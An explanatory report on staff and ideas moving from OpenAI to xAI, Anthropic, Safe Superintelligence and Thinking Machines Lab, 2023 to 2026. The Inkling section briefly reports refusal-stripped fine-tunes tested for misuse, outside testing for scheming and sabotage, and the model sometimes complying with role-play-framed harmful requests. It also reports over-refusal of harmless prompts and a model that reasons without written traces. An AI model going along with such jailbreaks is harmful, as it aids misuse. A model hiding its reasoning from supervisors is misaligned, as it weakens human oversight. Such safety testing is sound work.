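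xAI said it had trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. Scaling laws predict that an increase of this size will improve a model whoever trains it, as long as the team can keep the run going.

Few start-ups could have paid for this. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and later filed for a share sale. The filing shows that the AI business's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Gives First Look at Musk Rocket Company Finances* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives the business's losses as $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Musk also owned the social network X, so xAI did not have to find an audience. By March 2026, 117 million people a month used Grok's features, out of 550 million who used Grok or X.

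Despite its money and hardware, xAI did not become the leader. In March 2026 Musk acknowledged that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's current Codex product. A former employee told Field in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that the company had been "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never went beyond what its rivals had released. xAI lagged in coding even though Babuschkin had experience in it from two leading labs, so a founder's background is a poor guide to what the company will do well. In August SpaceX bought Cursor, the coding start-up whose data it was already using to train Grok, for $60 billion, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI再度挖角SpaceX AI领域核心销售负责人*.

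### Whether the founders had a research programme

Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that xAI's founders did not form "a coherent intellectual programme". They see no sign of systematic safety research, scaling-law analysis or new post-training methods in Grok's development, and they write that xAI never systematically applied Babuschkin's experience with reinforcement learning.

Much of the founders' earlier work concerned how to train large networks reliably. Ba co-wrote the paper on Adam, Szegedy co-wrote the one on batch normalisation, which steadies training, and Yang and Babuschkin co-wrote the one on μTransfer. Wu and Szegedy had also worked together on mathematical reasoning, including autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into a form a computer can check.

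xAI's announcement of Grok in 2023 included a research agenda that drew on this work. It proposed to use formal verification to make models' reasoning more reliable, to give human supervisors tools for checking a model's answers, and to make models harder to fool with manipulated inputs. Szegedy had led the paper that discovered such inputs a decade earlier.

The criticism fits what xAI published afterwards much better. xAI released Grok-1's weights with code for running the model but no paper on how it had trained it. When it announced Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI did describe its post-training. It said it had run reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the computing power used before, and had made training six times as efficient.

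If this is accurate, xAI used the kind of expertise Babuschkin had and developed new post-training methods. It did not explain them in enough detail for an outsider to tell what was new. OpenAI had already demonstrated reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a recipe for one in January 2025.

Szegedy seems to have taken the formal-verification work with him when he left xAI, and he later founded Math Inc., an autoformalisation start-up. So xAI's founders probably had a research programme, but the company pursued only parts of it.

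### The founders leave

Four of the eleven had left before SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The other seven left within eight weeks. They included Wu, who led work on reasoning, Zhang, who oversaw image generation, and Kroiss, who led pretraining. On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026).

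Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ba resigned after tensions over demands to improve the models. Field's source said many staff were disillusioned by the company's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. The merger may also have made leaving easier, because it gave xAI's shareholders stock in a company preparing to go public. The Next Web concludes that the problems were organisational. Insiders' accounts fit that conclusion, although founders who have just become much richer might also leave a well-run company.

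After leaving xAI, Babuschkin started an investment firm. He now runs River AI, which helps businesses customise open-source models. Axios (2026) reported in August that River AI had raised $1.1 billion. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Nordeen joined Anthropic in May to work on computing capacity.

Many less senior people also left. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and left after the acquisition, some of them for Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI hired Uday Ruddarraju, xAI's former head of infrastructure engineering; Brent Mayo, who had managed its data-centre construction; and a former head of sales. xAI has sued over trade secrets that it says former staff took to OpenAI.

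In these 2026 reports, every move between xAI and the two safety-motivated labs was away from xAI. The reports name no senior researcher who left OpenAI or Anthropic for xAI in 2025 or 2026. Some engineers may have done so without making the news, but xAI ran no recruitment drive comparable to Meta's.

On 6 May, the day Nordeen announced his move, Anthropic also agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's original Memphis site, which had grown to more than 220,000 chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In a post quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Musk said xAI had already moved its training to the second site. He also announced that xAI would stop operating as a separate company. Liang, in *Musk's xAI exit shows Anthropic's AI strength*, took this to mean that Musk was shutting xAI down, but SpaceX has continued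 to develop Grok.

### Links that do not depend on staff

xAI's personnel link to the safety-motivated labs was weak from the start, and it soon became weaker. After Babuschkin left in August 2025, none of the remaining founders had worked at OpenAI. If OpenAI's habits of testing and disclosure did reach xAI through its staff, they had little visible effect on the release of Grok 4, which came out without a safety report.

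xAI still drew on OpenAI's work. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported that Musk made this admission at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying xAI had distilled its models to some extent. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, which does not require hiring anyone from the other company. The new model can pick up some of the stronger one's abilities and habits of answering, but its developer does not learn how the other company produced them. Musk's admission does not establish how much xAI gained this way.

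Musk would very probably have founded xAI even if Babuschkin and Kosic had turned him down, with two more people from Google or DeepMind in their place, and Grok might have arrived a few months later. He would have been much less likely to start an AI company in 2023 if OpenAI had never existed, because he would have had no former project to compete with and no ChatGPT to respond to.

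## 2024: OpenAI's safety researchers disperse and Safe Superintelligence is founded

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, voted for the dismissal. He had sent directors a 52-page memo, drawing heavily on information from Mira Murati, that accused Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. That weekend the directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Sutskever apologised and signed it too, and Altman returned within a week. Sutskever then stepped down from the board and stayed away from the office.

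### The superalignment team

When the board acted, Sutskever and Jan Leike were leading a research team that OpenAI had announced in July 2023. It worked on "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI systems much more capable than people still act as people intend. RLHF relies on human judgement, which may fail when a system understands the subject better than the people judging it. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, check it carefully, and then use large amounts of computing power to let it work on stronger systems. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

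In the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the answers to language tasks, mistakes included, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 had closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

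The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half, so it was not simply copying its supervisor's errors. The share rose to almost 80 percent when the team added a training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers over the supervisor's. Plain fine-tuning did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the reward model's job in RLHF and the task closest to the team's real problem. It recovered only about 10 percent there.

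Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent.

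### Where people went

The table lists seven of the best-known people from OpenAI's safety and alignment work who left during 2024.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Went to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | April | His own investment firm | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, which he disputes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April | A non-profit he later founded | No longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly near AGI |
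| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, superalignment | May | Safe Superintelligence | A project of great personal meaning |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | May | Anthropic | Loss of trust in the leadership |
| John Schulman | Post-training, then alignment | August | Anthropic | Wanted to focus on alignment and do hands-on research |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for AGI | October | Independent policy work | Wanted to publish freely and be independent |
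| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | November | Thinking Machines Lab | Wanted something new after almost seven years |

Only Leike and Kokotajlo said they left because they distrusted OpenAI. Schulman wrote that the company's leaders had supported alignment research, and Sutskever wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman.

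These public statements are weak evidence of what people thought. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox three days after Sutskever's farewell, and OpenAI then dropped them. Sutskever also kept a stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court in 2026 that it was worth about $7 billion, slightly more than Bloomberg's estimate of his holding in his own company.

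Leike's move is the clearest case of someone taking a research programme to a new employer. He joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning and said he would continue the superalignment mission there. His new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, automated alignment research and ways for people to supervise systems they cannot fully check. But the move fails two of the four conditions for evidence of transfer, because Anthropic's researchers had already published work on supervising stronger systems in 2022, and OpenAI had published the weak-to-strong method, with code. Anthropic mainly gained someone who had run such a programme and cared enough about it to resign.

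Leike had worked on InstructGPT and Schulman had led post-training for ChatGPT, so they also brought Anthropic some of the post-training experience that its founding team had mostly lacked. But Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, before either of them joined, and Schulman left after only about six months for what became Thinking Machines Lab.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Levy had been a colleague of Sutskever's at OpenAI and that Gross had been an AI executive at Apple. In its founding statement, SSI described itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until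 it had built one.

The founders wanted to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They planned to treat both as technical problems that the same engineers would solve together. To keep the organisation from slowing them down, they wanted no product cycles, little management and no short-term commercial pressure.

OpenAI had explained its own strategy in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023). Altman argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and institutions time to adapt and let the company learn from real use.

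| | OpenAI by 2024 | SSI at its founding | Copied or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why build it | A lab that wants a good outcome must be at the frontier | A lab must build superintelligence to make it safe | Copied |
| Safety research | One part of the company | The purpose of the whole company | Copied and enlarged |
| Products | ChatGPT and paid access for developers | None before superintelligence | Rejected |
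| Release | Step by step, so that society can adapt | Only when the system is ready | Rejected |
| Money | Investors and customers | Investors only | Customers rejected |
| Legal form | Non-profit in control of a for-profit arm | Ordinary for-profit company | Rejected |
| Publication | Less than in 2015, but still papers and system cards | No research | OpenAI's growing secrecy, taken further |

An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* endorsed a joke that the company sounded like "OpenAI Original", likening it to Coca-Cola's return to its classic recipe. SSI resembled the early OpenAI in being free of products, but it did not repeat OpenAI's 2015 promises about publishing research and spreading the technology widely. It also did not adopt the non-profit form, which at OpenAI had failed to keep Altman out once the staff and Microsoft sided with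 him.

The founding statement also leaves open how SSI will keep funding its research without selling products. OpenAI began without products too, and set up its for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing. SSI's investors may be more patient than customers, but they expect a return eventually.

### Sutskever revises the plan

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person), and because he had come to see great value in having the most powerful AI out in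 the world where people can see it.

He argued that people, including most who work on AI, cannot imagine powerful AI by reading an essay about what it will do, and need to watch it in action. If companies showed the public what they had, he said, governments would want to act and the companies would become more careful. He had changed his mind about this over the previous year, and said it might affect SSI's plans.

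Patel's stronger argument for gradual release was that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever didn't dispute the examples, but replied that even a straight-shot company would release its system gradually, and that the real choice was what to release first. This position is much closer to OpenAI's than the founding statement was. But it doesn't fully answer Patel, because if the first system released is already superintelligent, an early failure could be far worse than a bug in Linux.

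Sutskever had also changed his description of the product. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but learns very quickly, and who goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Researchers call this continual learning, because the model keeps acquiring skills after release, whereas today's models largely stop learning before release. A superintelligence of this kind would need a period of trial and error in real jobs. That makes SSI's promise to keep safety ahead harder to fulfil, since the system would keep changing after its pre-release tests.

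Sutskever's third revision concerned scaling, and it partly contradicted a belief he had done much to establish at OpenAI. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make models better but wouldn't transform everything, and that pretraining would run out of data.

He was most specific about reinforcement learning. In the simplest way of training a reasoning model, the model works through a long problem, receives one score at the end, and training applies that score to every step. A value function V estimates partway through how well the attempt is going, so each step can have its own score:

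score for a step = V(after the step) − V(before it)

If a wrong turn in a proof lowers the estimated chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, the model can learn from that drop without waiting for the attempt to fail. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought a model could learn the same things more slowly without them.

Sutskever considered poor generalisation the deeper problem. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

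He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He clarified shortly afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The clarification has held up better than the original remark, because models have continued to improve quickly. It is harder to settle whether they lack something important, and SSI has not published anything that would help.

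### Gross, Nvidia and a rumoured model

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. In March 2025 it had about 20 employees and no revenue, so investors were paying mostly for Sutskever's record.

Meta offered to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence group that summer, and Sutskever replaced him. When Patel suggested that people don't usually leave a company on the verge of breakthroughs, Sutskever replied that Gross had in a sense accepted Meta's offer, had received a lot of cash as a result, and was the only person from SSI to join Meta. That explanation is plausible, though Sutskever had more reason than anyone to offer it. Gross had never worked at OpenAI, so anything he knew about its methods came second-hand from Sutskever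 and Levy.

Sutskever argued that SSI could compete with $3 billion because larger rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their researchers' time on product features, which reduces their advantage in research. He added that the transformer was developed without using more than 64 chips for any one experiment. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI spreads its money over many projects. His argument is reasonable for testing a new idea, but he conceded that more computing power helps a company build the best system.

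Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and wrote that its research was now worth scaling, according to Dina. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest systems and should increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

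Neither company disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, but Verdict noted that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion. That makes $8 billion with the $3 billion Sutskever had mentioned. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, perhaps because some accounts include only $2 billion from the earlier rounds.

In August a rumour spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on a podcast that the company planned a launch that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then posted that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it, but his firm has invested in SSI, so people assumed he meant SSI's. 凤凰网 reported that another commentator had shared a rumour, which he called unverified, of a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside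 the leading group. All of this is hearsay, some of it from people who may profit if SSI becomes more valuable. SSI had released no known model by mid-November 2026.

If SSI releases something short of superintelligence, it will have abandoned the most distinctive part of its original plan. Officially, the plan hasn't changed, and in the July announcement NVIDIA and SSI still used the phrase "straight-shot" and described a single product (NVIDIA, 2026).

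### What Sutskever took with him

Sutskever almost certainly left OpenAI with valuable unpublished knowledge. The July announcement credits him with leading the research behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company first presented in September 2024, four months after he left. The practice therefore existed at OpenAI but was not yet public when he left, which meets two of the conditions for evidence of transfer that most other cases fail.

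Nobody outside SSI can tell whether the company used it. SSI has published no papers, models or system cards to compare with OpenAI's. Without papers, there are no author lists to study, as there are for Anthropic, and SSI has discouraged its staff from naming the company on their professional profiles. Nvidia got "rare access" to the research before investing, according to the announcement, but it now has a financial interest in praising that research. Sutskever has said publicly that the work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which is too vague to show what the research involves.

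Any head start Sutskever had on reasoning models was also short, because DeepSeek published its recipe when SSI was seven months old. If he is right that SSI's approach differs from everyone else's, his more lasting advantage may be knowing what OpenAI had already tried and where the results disappointed him, which would let SSI skip those experiments.

Sutskever's experience of OpenAI's management may have mattered more. People who leave in protest know in detail what went wrong and can design the next company to avoid the same problems. The superalignment team had to compete with products for computing power, and SSI has no products. OpenAI's frequent launches put pressure on its safety work, and SSI promised to insulate itself from such pressure. SSI kept the parts of OpenAI's approach that Sutskever is not known to have objected to, such as the belief that a lab must build the technology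 to make it safe. This is the pattern one would expect if SSI's strategy was a reaction against OpenAI's.

The idea that Sutskever designed SSI as a correction of OpenAI remains an inference. He has not said so publicly, and his farewell was friendly. He might have made the same choices simply because he disliked running a product business. A strategy formed in opposition to a former employer can also weaken once its author is away from the dispute, and by late 2025 Sutskever had accepted much of OpenAI's case for gradual release.

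OpenAI's leaders have since moved towards one of Sutskever's positions. He told Patel that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, perhaps by agreement, though he did not know how. A year later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on such limits and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Sutskever had predicted that companies' safety strategies would converge as AI became more powerful, regardless of who worked at each company. If he is right, the fact that two companies share a strategy is even weaker evidence of staff influence than the fact that they share a technique.

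## 2025 and 2026: Thinking Machines Lab, from founding to first model

Sutskever's company has published almost nothing, but Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab has described much of its work in public, so outsiders can check more of what its founders brought from OpenAI. Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration, and began raising money within a month. Veeravalli (2026) writes in *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that people close to Murati saw no clear product plan at that stage, though she was already recruiting OpenAI researchers. A former OpenAI employee explained the appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

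Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025 with a team of about 30. Roughly two-thirds came from OpenAI and others from Meta and Mistral, according to Business Standard's *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker* (2025). All six co-founders had worked at OpenAI.

| Co-founder | Work at OpenAI | Left Thinking Machines Lab | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
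| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Still there in August 2026 | |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, post-training for ChatGPT | Still there in August 2026 | |
| Andrew Tulloch | Training infrastructure and evaluation | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research, post-training | January 2026 | OpenAI, until June 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Training infrastructure and evaluation | January 2026 | OpenAI |
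| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Anthropic's founders had mostly worked on pretraining, whereas Schulman and Zoph had both led post-training. The group also had experience from outside OpenAI. Zoph had earlier spent six years at Google, Tulloch had worked at Meta, and Schulman came from Anthropic.

At the launch, Murati said the company would develop research and products together so that it could learn from real use, according to Silicon UK's *Mira Murati AI Startup Launches With Some Familiar Faces*. Her reasoning was close to OpenAI's argument for gradual release, which Sutskever had rejected eight months earlier. She also promised to publish papers and code often, much as OpenAI had in 2015. By July 2025 investors had put in $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, although the company had no product for sale.

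### Tinker and low-rank adaptation

Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, in October 2025. A customer chooses a base model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and writes the training program on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab runs the program on its cluster and deals with hardware failures. Customers write their own training methods and can take the resulting weights elsewhere, whereas OpenAI, which had sold fine-tuning for years, kept the weights and offered only a few methods.

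A Stanford group used Tinker to train a Llama model on chemistry problems and raised its accuracy from 15 to 50 percent, according to Veeravalli. The hedge fund Bridgewater pays to use Tinker to improve models on financial tasks.

Tinker relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that researchers at Microsoft published in 2021. It works as follows.

1. The service loads the base model and freezes its parameters. Each layer consists mostly of large tables of numbers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them.
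2. Beside each table it places two thin ones, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. If r is 16, the two hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as W.
3. The layer now calculates with W + (α/r) × BA, where α is a fixed scaling number. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
4. Training changes only A and B, using whatever examples or rewards the customer supplies.
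5. The customer keeps A and B as a small file, which works only together with the original model.

Because nobody alters the base model, many customers can share one copy of it on the same chips, which makes the service much cheaper to run.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), Schulman and colleagues examined when this shortcut loses no quality. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with r = 1. They argue that a single right-or-wrong score carries so little information that a small adapter has plenty of room for it. A very large supervised dataset can contain more information than the adapter can hold, and LoRA then falls behind. Veeravalli's summary, that LoRA can equal full fine-tuning, is therefore right only within limits.

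Schulman's years of work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI probably helped the team ask this question. But the method came from Microsoft and the experiments were new, so the post contains no recognisable OpenAI technique.

### Distillation and interaction models

The post on distillation has a more suggestive history. Kevin Lu, whom OpenAI credits as one of the leads on its small model GPT-4o mini, wrote *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) with colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. In ordinary distillation, which xAI used on OpenAI's models, the model being trained (the student) only copies a stronger one (the teacher), so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each piece of text:

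score = log(teacher's probability for the piece) − log(student's probability for the piece)

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to produce that word. The student learns from every word, which is much the same benefit that Sutskever hoped to get from value functions.

Lu credited earlier versions of the method to researchers at Google DeepMind and to Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen team had reported that it beat reinforcement learning on a mathematics test, 74 percent to 68, with about a tenth of the computing time. OpenAI has not explained how it trained GPT-4o mini, so outsiders can't tell whether Lu used a similar method there.

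Interaction models have the clearest link to an OpenAI product. Murati previewed them in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). Most voice assistants wait for the user to finish before replying. An interaction model takes in sound and video and produces speech in alternating 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen while it talks, interrupt, or react to something it sees. A second model works on harder questions in the background.

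In May 2024 Murati had presented GPT-4o, OpenAI's model for live spoken conversation, and Zoph was one of the two researchers who demonstrated it on stage. So two of the six founders had already worked on the problem that the new system addresses. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4o, so interaction models are a good candidate for a case where founders brought private knowledge with them, but Thinking Machines Lab has not published how it trained those models either.

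### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each piece of text. Like Grok-1, the model is divided into experts. Each layer has 256, six of which process each piece of text, along with two that are always active. Inkling reads text, images and audio, and writes text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it.

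Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion pieces of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model briefly on data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It used most of its post-training computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

The company named many of its sources, and few of them came from OpenAI. Inkling's arrangement of experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3, although Zoph had co-written a well-known Google paper on mixture-of-experts models in 2021. Its method of tracking word order comes from 2018 Google research. Some of its training settings draw on work that Jeremy Bernstein, who came from MIT, published at Thinking Machines Lab.

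One part of the training does go back to a founder's time at OpenAI. In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman argued that language models make things up partly because training on human answers teaches them to answer even when they don't know. He proposed reinforcement learning that gives the most reward to confident correct answers and the least to confident wrong ones. The company trained Inkling on short factual questions with rewards of this type. If, for example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.75. Anyone could have taken the idea from the lecture, so it fails the publicity test, but Schulman's presence is probably one reason the company used it.

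The company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, and its own comparison supports that. GLM 5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, and the last two columns show closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Inkling | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
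| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 77.6 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 95.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 63.5 |
| FORTRESS (refusing harmful requests) | 78.0 | 71.3 | 82.4 | 96.0 |
| FORTRESS (answering harmless look-alikes) | 95.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 55.1 |

Thinking Machines Lab had $2 billion and a team with extensive OpenAI experience, but its model Inkling did worse than a Chinese open-weight model on difficult questions and software work. Inkling was the company's first large training run, and Willison welcomed it as a competitive American alternative to the Chinese models.

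The company claims that its model has the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it compared on the FORTRESS benchmark, but the margin is thin. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 77.6 on the harmful requests, although it also refused more harmless ones.

Refusals protect little in an open-weight model, because anyone can train them away. Thinking Machines Lab therefore made versions of Inkling that comply with harmful requests and tested how much they could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, as described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company found that these versions gave no meaningful help beyond what existing open-weight models provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.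 According to the model card, Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed as role-play.

In August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, it had published a study that used the same kind of adversarial fine-tuning. By then all six founders had left OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab cites the study and credits OpenAI with the framework, so the company probably learned this safety practice from the study.

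### Customisation, open weights and published methods

OpenAI's main business is selling access to general-purpose models whose weights it keeps private. Thinking Machines Lab is betting that many companies would rather have a model they can adapt to their own work. It gets its revenue from Tinker and does not try to earn money from Inkling itself, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. A good free model gives customers another reason to pay for fine-tuning. A June 2026 paper that the company wrote with Bridgewater provides some evidence for the bet. mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, summarises its finding as a fine-tuned open model outperforming the best closed ones at a tenth of the price. Both partners had an interest in that result, and the paper tested a specialised financial task, the kind that suits fine-tuning.

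The company argues for open weights partly because, without strong open models, the skill of training AI may become concentrated in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. It also accepts that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. It therefore proposes widening access in stages, from selected users to monitored public access, then hosted fine-tuning, and finally downloadable weights if the evidence supports it.

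This policy resembles what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, when Murati worked there. OpenAI withheld the full model over fears of misuse, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati may apply the same case-by-case logic and keep later models closed. So far the gaps between stages have been short. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company offered the model through Tinker with closed weights on 5 November 2026 and intended to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing.

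The company has published more about its models than OpenAI now does about its main ones. It described Inkling's architecture, optimiser and reward design in enough detail for specialists to learn from them, though it did not release the training data. Two weeks after Inkling 2 Small, it released a model that runs its middle layers three times for each piece of text. Such a model can reason more without writing its reasoning down, which could make it harder to supervise. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the length of task a research version could manage without written reasoning rose from 16 to 37 seconds of human working time as the passes increased from one to three.

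Murati's strategy therefore combines ideas from several periods of OpenAI's history. The promise to publish comes from 2015, the staged releases come from 2019, and the wish to learn from users comes from the ChatGPT years. The emphasis on customisation is mostly Thinking Machines' own.

### The departures

Tulloch left first, returning to Meta in October 2025. Meta had approached more than a dozen Thinking Machines researchers, and Tulloch had initially declined a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over several years.

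On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Within an hour Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports both accounts.

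The two versions are compatible, since a manager can fire someone who already plans to leave. Veeravalli adds that the three men had told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and wanted Zoph to have the final say on technical decisions, while Murati was unhappy with Zoph's productivity. By then the three had been talking to OpenAI and Meta. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had more to do with money than anything else, and mentioned earlier frustration over unclear product plans.

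Weng resigned in late July, two weeks after Inkling's release, writing that the stress and workload had become more than her health could sustain. The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Thirteen of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had already left by May, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

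### What the returning staff could bring back

These people had learned much of what they knew at OpenAI, so OpenAI partly recovered its own expertise. But they had also spent between one and two years building a new lab, and had seen a competitor's plans, customers and failed experiments. Weng was still there when the first model was finished, so she may know how the company made Inkling-Small perform roughly as well as Inkling with little more than a quarter of the parameters. The company attributes this to better pretraining data and an improved recipe, which it has only partly described.

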